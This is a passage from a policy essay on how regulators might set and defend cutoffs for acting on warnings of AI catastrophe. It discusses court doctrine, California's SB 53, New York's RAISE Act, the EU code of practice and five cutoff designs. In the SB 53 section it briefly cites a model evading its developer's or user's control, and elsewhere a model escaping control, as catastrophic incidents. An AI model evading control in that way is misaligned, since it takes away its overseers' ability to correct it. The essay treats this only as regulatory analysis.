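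In the model, a "red line event" is a scenario whose expected loss would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI. If the scenario writers and the underwriters are both too anxious, a single inflated estimate can cross that line, and the model shows that this happens more easily in the early rounds. Suppose the regulator acts when the average estimate exceeds $300 billion. If one earlier scenario came out at $10 billion and the next at $1 trillion, the average jumps to $505 billion. If nine earlier scenarios had averaged $10 billion, the same $1 trillion estimate would raise the average only to $109 billion.

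The remedy is to separate the scenario writers from the underwriters, so that the writers can be as gloomy as they like provided that the underwriters are sceptical. In the model, this improves the estimates if the underwriters cut a scenario's probability quickly enough as it becomes more exaggerated. Karnofsky wanted the same discount for large claims, but here an institution applies it instead of a formula. Carpenter and colleagues also warn against letting an imagined end of the world automatically trigger the most restrictive response. Any exercise that includes the worst case should also include humanity's likely best response to it.

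The proposal is untested, and the model assumes that the underwriters have good judgement. Insurers develop that judgement by losing money when they set prices badly. Nobody would collect on a policy against extinction, so an underwriter who put the probability at 10% would lose no more from a mistake than one who put it at 1 in a billion. The exercise should work much better for smaller disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, where estimates could at least show whether the underwriters had good judgement.

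### Who gains from a warning

An indifferent underwriter would still be an improvement, because almost everyone who speaks about AI catastrophe has something to gain. Warnings bring researchers funding and attention, evaluators such as METR more work, and officials more powers. When an AI company warns that its systems may soon improve themselves, it also advertises them. Anthropic disclosed that it had crossed its threshold while preparing to sell shares, when it had a legal reason to admit risks and a commercial reason to sound powerful. Leading companies can afford to comply with rules that would put a small competitor out of business, and companies that are behind gain from a pause that holds back the leader.

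People have at least as much to gain from dismissing a warning as from raising one. A company that keeps releasing models while others wait can take their customers, and its investors would lose money in a slowdown. Politicians who promise growth don't want to be blamed for stopping it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers, including Roger Boisjoly, had warned against launching in the cold, but they had no large trials from which to estimate a probability, and NASA, which wanted to launch, dismissed their warning.

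A speaker's interests affect how much we should discount a claim, but not whether it is true. The best evidence comes from people whose claims go against their own interests. CERN competed with Brookhaven and could have gained from a delay to Brookhaven's collider, RHIC, so its physicists' verdict that RHIC was safe looks more credible than Brookhaven's own. But CERN was planning similar collisions, and a finding of danger would have threatened those too. Ord and colleagues argue that a collider's advocates are biased toward finding it safe, just as its protesters are biased toward finding it dangerous.

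Officials can ask the same question about each request in an AI warning. Anthropic risked embarrassment by inviting METR inside for eleven weeks and lost time by delaying its next model, so both actions make its warnings somewhat more credible. Calling for a law that would also bind Google requires less sacrifice, and the law would remove the disadvantage of waiting alone. The redactions make the warnings less credible, because they could hide an exaggeration.

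## How could a regulator defend a cutoff?

Officials who discount each claim by its source and support still need a rule they can publish and apply to everybody. Any such rule has a cutoff, and anyone who falls just on the wrong side will call it arbitrary. If a government ignores risks below 1 in 10,000, it is hard to see why it shouldn't ignore risks below 1 in 9,000 instead.

Regulators' practice supports the complaint. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reviewed limits in aviation, shipping, nuclear power and other industries, and concluded that most regulators seem to have copied them from somewhere else. Where regulators didn't copy, their limits differ enormously. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British limits on transporting dangerous substances allow a yearly probability of 1 in a million, while Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed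 installations allow only 1 in 100 billion.

### Courts ask for reasons

A cutoff can be in roughly the right place even if its exact position is arbitrary. Nobody can explain why people may vote at 18 and not at 17 years and 11 months, but a voting age of 6 or 60 would clearly be wrong.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American judges strike down an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", not because they would have picked a different number. In *WorldCom v. FCC* (2001), the D.C. Circuit upheld the percentages that the telecoms regulator had chosen as triggers for relaxing price controls. The judges asked whether the agency's numbers fell within a "zone of reasonableness", "not whether its numbers are precisely right".

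Cutoffs sometimes fail this test. The same regulator once barred any cable company from serving more than 30% of the country's subscribers. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit struck down the limit because the agency had not properly considered competition from satellite television. The court did not propose a better percentage.

The Supreme Court has even let an agency count a risk as zero. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), it upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction that its licensing boards assume permanently stored nuclear waste would do no significant environmental harm. The commission had openly discussed the assumption's uncertainty, used it only for a narrow purpose, and made deliberately pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the same calculation. The justices added that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at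 the frontiers of science".

An agency could defend a cutoff for AI warnings in the same way, if it showed its calculations. In the hypothetical case, if the catastrophe is five years away, the cap on research is worth its cost to living Americans at a 3% discount rate but not at 7%. An agency that published only the 3% result would risk having a court send the decision back.

This kind of review catches carelessness better than bad judgement. An agency that explained itself well could probably defend a cutoff of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. Judges would also ask whether the agency had the power to act at all. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, and imposing a $300 billion cap would surely be one. In 2024 it ruled that judges, not agencies, have the final say on what an ambiguous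 statute means. A regulator would therefore want Congress to write the cutoff into law or authorize the regulator to choose one. The FDA lacked that authority when it tried to exempt harmless dyes.

### Cutoffs on evidence

A cutoff can exclude a claim because the chance of disaster is too small, or because too little evidence supports the claim, however likely the claimant says disaster is. European courts use a cutoff on evidence.

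Farmers used to feed an antibiotic called virginiamycin to animals to make them grow faster. In 1998 the EU banned this use, fearing that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make a related human medicine less effective. Its own scientific committee had advised that the evidence didn't justify a ban. Pfizer, which made the drug, sued and lost in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002).

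The Court of First Instance held that governments may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. They may act without conclusive proof if the data available at the time adequately support the existence of the risk. Politicians then decide how much risk to accept. They may depart from their scientific advisers if they give reasons of comparable scientific weight.

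The World Trade Organization (WTO) drew a similar line in *EC–Hormones* (1998), after the United States and Canada challenged an EU ban on beef from cattle raised with growth hormones. WTO rules require countries to base food safety measures on a risk assessment. The WTO's Appellate Body held that such an assessment can't cover "theoretical uncertainty," the doubt that always remains because science can't prove that a substance will never hurt anyone. It also refused to require a minimum size of risk.

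Testimony in a WTO dispute shows the difference between a cutoff for probability and a cutoff for evidence. An expert estimated that about 110,000 in every million women would develop breast cancer, and that perhaps one of those cases would come from eating hormone-treated beef. The Appellate Body gave his estimate little weight because it was a single opinion not based on studies of hormone residues in meat, not because a one-in-a-million risk was too small to count. The EU lost, kept its ban anyway, and faced American tariffs on more than $100 million of its exports a year.

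The chance of a planet-killing asteroid this century is about 1 in 1.5 million, which is below a probability cutoff of 1 in 10,000, but the evidence for the risk is strong enough to pass an evidence cutoff easily. A stranger's threat to end humanity unless he gets five dollars fails both. An evidence cutoff also resists some of the tricks that defeat a probability cutoff. A company that splits a risky research programme into 20 stages divides the probability for each stage by 20, but the evidence about each stage is as strong as the evidence about the whole. An evidence cutoff also blocks Tarsney's circle of deals, which requires a government to ignore a well-understood 1 in 12,500 chance of a loss.

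Some arbitrariness remains, though, because officials have to decide what "adequately" means, and a claim that falls just short still drops from full weight to none. Turner and Hartzell's objection also applies, since a demanding standard would rule out precaution when the science is young. The claim that AI research is speeding up would probably pass the *Pfizer* test, because METR measured the speedup from inside a company. The claim that this speedup could lead to catastrophe rests on a described mechanism, opinion surveys and incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, and judges could accept or reject it.

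### What the AI laws fix

California's transparency law for AI developers, SB 53, centers on "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the law, defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

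New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition almost word for word. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that an earlier version was narrower, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. That wording would have excluded the invented case, because the chance of extinction there is only 4% even if the warning is true.

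The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains no figure for severity or probability. Companies that sign it decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but they must consider both severity and probability, and write down and justify their criteria. They also accept that precaution matters most where the science does not yet allow a complete assessment. CSET points out that the companies must define their risk tiers in advance, in measurable terms, so they can't loosen them just before a release.

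| Text | Severity | Probability | Who sets the working threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | Each large developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same | The same | Each large developer |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No figure | Each company that signs, with written reasons |

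None of the three specifies a probability. The two American laws set a minimum severity but no maximum, so an accident that kills 51 people falls into the same category as the extinction of humanity. It is unclear whether a 0.4% risk of extinction is "material", or whether a 1-in-a-million risk would be.

The vagueness causes few problems now, because a developer whose model poses such a risk mainly has to publish its safety procedures and report to the state. California and New York both require large developers to submit summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. If Congress attached a research cap to the same words, every company facing it would have $300 billion at stake, and so a reason to litigate the meaning of "material".

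Acceleration itself isn't on the list of dangerous conduct either. If a company's AI systems were speeding up their own development, that would count as a catastrophic risk under these laws only if it led to one of the listed incidents, most plausibly a model escaping control.

### Numbers proposed since 2024

Koessler and colleagues wanted companies and governments to state directly how much risk is too much. A company might say that its system must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Most AI companies instead use capability thresholds, which specify what a model can do before extra safeguards apply. These are easier to test, but a model's abilities are only a rough guide to the harm it will cause.

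They recommended using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and using those thresholds to trigger action. Risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They also thought regulators were the most legitimate people to set the limits. Setting a limit in advance also helps because a company that sees its risk estimate first has an incentive to judge it acceptable.

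Companies have mostly not stated their risk tolerance as a quantified severity and probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's safety policy 0% on this criterion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) confirms that capability thresholds remain the norm and lists several 2025 proposals for adding quantitative risk tiers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that a threshold phrase like "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons identifies a real concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently.

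In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the companies' language into common numbers. For misuse, they start from expected harm, which they get by multiplying the number of attacks a year, the chance that each succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. This works tolerably for cyberattacks, where victims report losses and researchers can test models on simulated networks. It produced no usable number for biological weapons, because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that nobody can check the estimates against outcomes.

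They call estimating the harm from automated AI research "not currently feasible" and didn't attempt it. They set a threshold for speed instead, which a company crosses when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than the old trend for at least three months. They took the number from the companies' own policies. Anthropic's policy refers to two years of progress in one, which is 12 months more than the trend. Five times the normal pace for three months gives 15 months of progress, also 12 more than the trend. OpenAI's policy refers to progress in a fifth of the usual time.

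They tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2026. Anthropic's best model 134 days earlier had scored 145, so scores rose at a rate of about 44 points a year, compared with 16 in the earlier baseline period. This speedup of about 2.7 times fell short of the threshold.

A regulator could check this rule from outside a company, which is an advantage over any rule based on the probability of extinction. But the rule is very loose. A company could run at three times the old pace for five years, gaining ten extra years of progress, without triggering it. The rule would also trigger late if the warnings are right. On Chan and colleagues' central figures, progress reaches five times today's pace about 15 months after full automation and ten times about two months later. Measuring against the slower trend of 2024 would trigger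 the rule a few months earlier. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is backward-looking and present it as a minimum that every company should be able to accept.

### Five designs

None of these proposals combines a standard for evidence, a way to add up risks and a limit on the stakes. The table applies five possible features of a cutoff, one at a time, to the six-month cap and to the stranger's threat, which has a 1 in a quadrillion chance of being real.

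| Feature | Six-month cap | Five dollars for the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard of evidence | The danger counts, but the cost still has to be weighed | Refuse |
| One line, at 1 in 10,000, for the whole policy | The danger counts, but the cost still has to be weighed | Refuse, unless officials group him with the AI warnings |
| Test of risk reduction, with 10^17 future lives | Passes, unless the cap adds a larger risk | Pay |
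| Ceiling on stakes, at all living Americans | Passes by 18% | Refuse, by 58 cents |
| Independent estimates with an expiry date | Passes for six months | No answer without a limit on the stakes |

### A minimum standard of evidence

A law could require regulators to consider a claimed catastrophe only if someone explains how it would happen and supports each step with evidence that outsiders can check. The stranger offers neither, so that claim would not count. The AI acceleration warning would meet this standard, though METR's measurements support the 10% chance that it is true far better than the surveys support the 4% chance that a true warning leads to catastrophe. The standard would also rule out inflated counts of future lives.

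This approach leaves the companies in control of the evidence, and a company that wanted to stay below the standard could redact even more than Anthropic did. SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets and security but requires developers to keep the unredacted version for five years. A stronger law could give a regulator access to the unredacted versions and treat a claim as supported if a company refused to provide them.

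A fanatic will say that a claim without evidence still has some probability, and that with 10^17 lives at stake, even an unsupported 1-in-a-billion chance is worth acting on. The best reply is that unsupported claims can be made for and against any precaution, including claims that the precaution would itself cause a disaster. The sceptic would welcome the evidence standard but argue that surveys of worried researchers don't meet it. If officials agreed, they would disregard the 4% and drop the cap.

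### One line for a whole policy

American rocket regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million on each of a launch's three main dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. As Koessler and colleagues recount, the regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but nobody had to argue anymore about which danger belonged under which limit.

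An AI law could similarly set one cutoff for the combined risk of existential catastrophe from all automated AI research over ten years. The 100 small warnings that add up to 0.5% would exceed a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, and so would the 0.1% risk that a company splits into 20 stages. The law would have to specify that officials compare the baseline risk with the cutoff, because the cap's effect on that risk is smaller than the cutoff.

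Someone still has to decide which risks the policy covers, and the stranger can always claim that his weapon is an AI. Applying the cutoff also requires a probability that nobody can measure. A sceptic would note that the lowest figure from forecasting tournaments, for a somewhat different catastrophe, is 0.01%, exactly at the cutoff. Whether a government judged the risk to be above the cutoff would then depend on whom it asked. A fanatic would object to allowing even a 1 in 10,000 risk, since with 10^17 lives at stake it means 10 trillion expected deaths.

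### A test of risk reduction

Under this design, the agency has to show how much a response lowers the risk, net of any risk it adds, and that the reduction is worth the cost. It can compare responses by their cost per unit of risk reduced. The cap costs $3.75 billion for each one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction, and that reduction is worth $4.4 billion to living Americans. If embedded auditors cost $2 billion and averted 0.5% of the baseline risk (both figures are invented), they would cost $100 million per one-in-a-million reduction. The government should pay for the auditors first and then assess what the cap would add.

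The test answers the objection that a policy can address an enormous danger while barely changing it. It also accounts for other catastrophes that a policy could make more likely, because a cap that adds more risk than it removes fails the test however little it costs.

Whether a regulator can defend a cutoff depends heavily on what officials assume everyone else will do. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company measures its own risk against what its competitors would do anyway, all of them can behave recklessly while each calls its own contribution small. Governments can make the same mistake if Washington treats a cap as pointless because it expects Beijing to carry on, and Beijing reasons the same way about Washington.

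Fanatics and sceptics could both accept this test, which suggests that it doesn't resolve much of their disagreement. The fanatic, who would also pay the stranger, would enter 10^17 lives, and the cap would then need to reduce the risk by only 1 in 4 trillion. The sceptic would ask for evidence that a six-month cap averts 2% of the risk, and there isn't any.

### A ceiling on the stakes

A legislature could cap the loss counted for any claim, for example at $4.4 quadrillion, the loss from the deaths of all living Americans. That would answer the objection that an advocate can inflate the loss at will by assuming a larger future.

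At that ceiling, removing the stranger's 1 in a quadrillion threat is worth $4.42, so the government would refuse to pay him five dollars but would pay four. If the ceiling covers all 8 billion people alive, removing the threat is worth $104. A ceiling protects a government from ruinous demands, but the government also needs a standard of evidence to stop people from making small demands over and over.

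It also does nothing about exaggerated probabilities, and somebody has to choose where to set it, which is the same problem as with K. "Everyone this government answers to" is at least a reason that a court or a voter could recognise.

The fanatic objects that a ceiling based only on living Americans counts about one in every 300 million of the lives at stake. A sceptic would say that the ceiling, $4.4 quadrillion, is too high to be much of a limit. Officials could still justify spending $44 trillion to remove each percentage point of claimed risk, so the sceptic would want a second limit on what they may spend or forbid, whatever the result of the calculation.

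### Independent estimates that expire

Officials, companies and campaigners all have a stake in the probabilities, so a law could assign the estimating to people who don't. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each link in a chain of events to different assessors. In the invented case, one panel would estimate the chance that the warning is true, another the chance that a true warning leads to catastrophe, and another the share of the risk that the cap averts. If no panel saw the others' figures, none could tell whether its own estimate would push the result past the break-even point of 1 in 15,000.

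The cap would lapse on a fixed date unless fresh estimates supported it. If the panel had lowered its estimate of the chance that the warning is true from 10% to 8% by the end of the six months, the cap's benefit to living Americans would fall to $283 billion, less than its cost, and the cap would end. Unlike Cheney's doctrine, this rule requires someone to investigate whether the threat is real. An expiry date also makes it harder for officials to keep emergency powers after the emergency.

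Current AI rules include reviews, but nothing like this. Signatories of the EU code reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months. California's yearly review covers who counts as a frontier developer, but not the thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion. From 2028, New York's yearly reports can recommend changes to any part of the law.

Even a disinterested panel would have no record of correct forecasts about extinction, and it would see only what the companies showed it. Renewal can also become routine. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than four decades later. Congress could guard against that by requiring a vote for each renewal instead of a president's signature.

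A sceptic would probably like this design best, because restrictions end by default. A fanatic would worry that the cap could lapse just as the research loop took hold, and would want to keep it until a panel cleared the research. Congress could set different defaults for different rules. It could keep reporting rules in force until someone repeals them, since they cost little and give the panels evidence, and let research caps lapse unless someone makes the case for them again.
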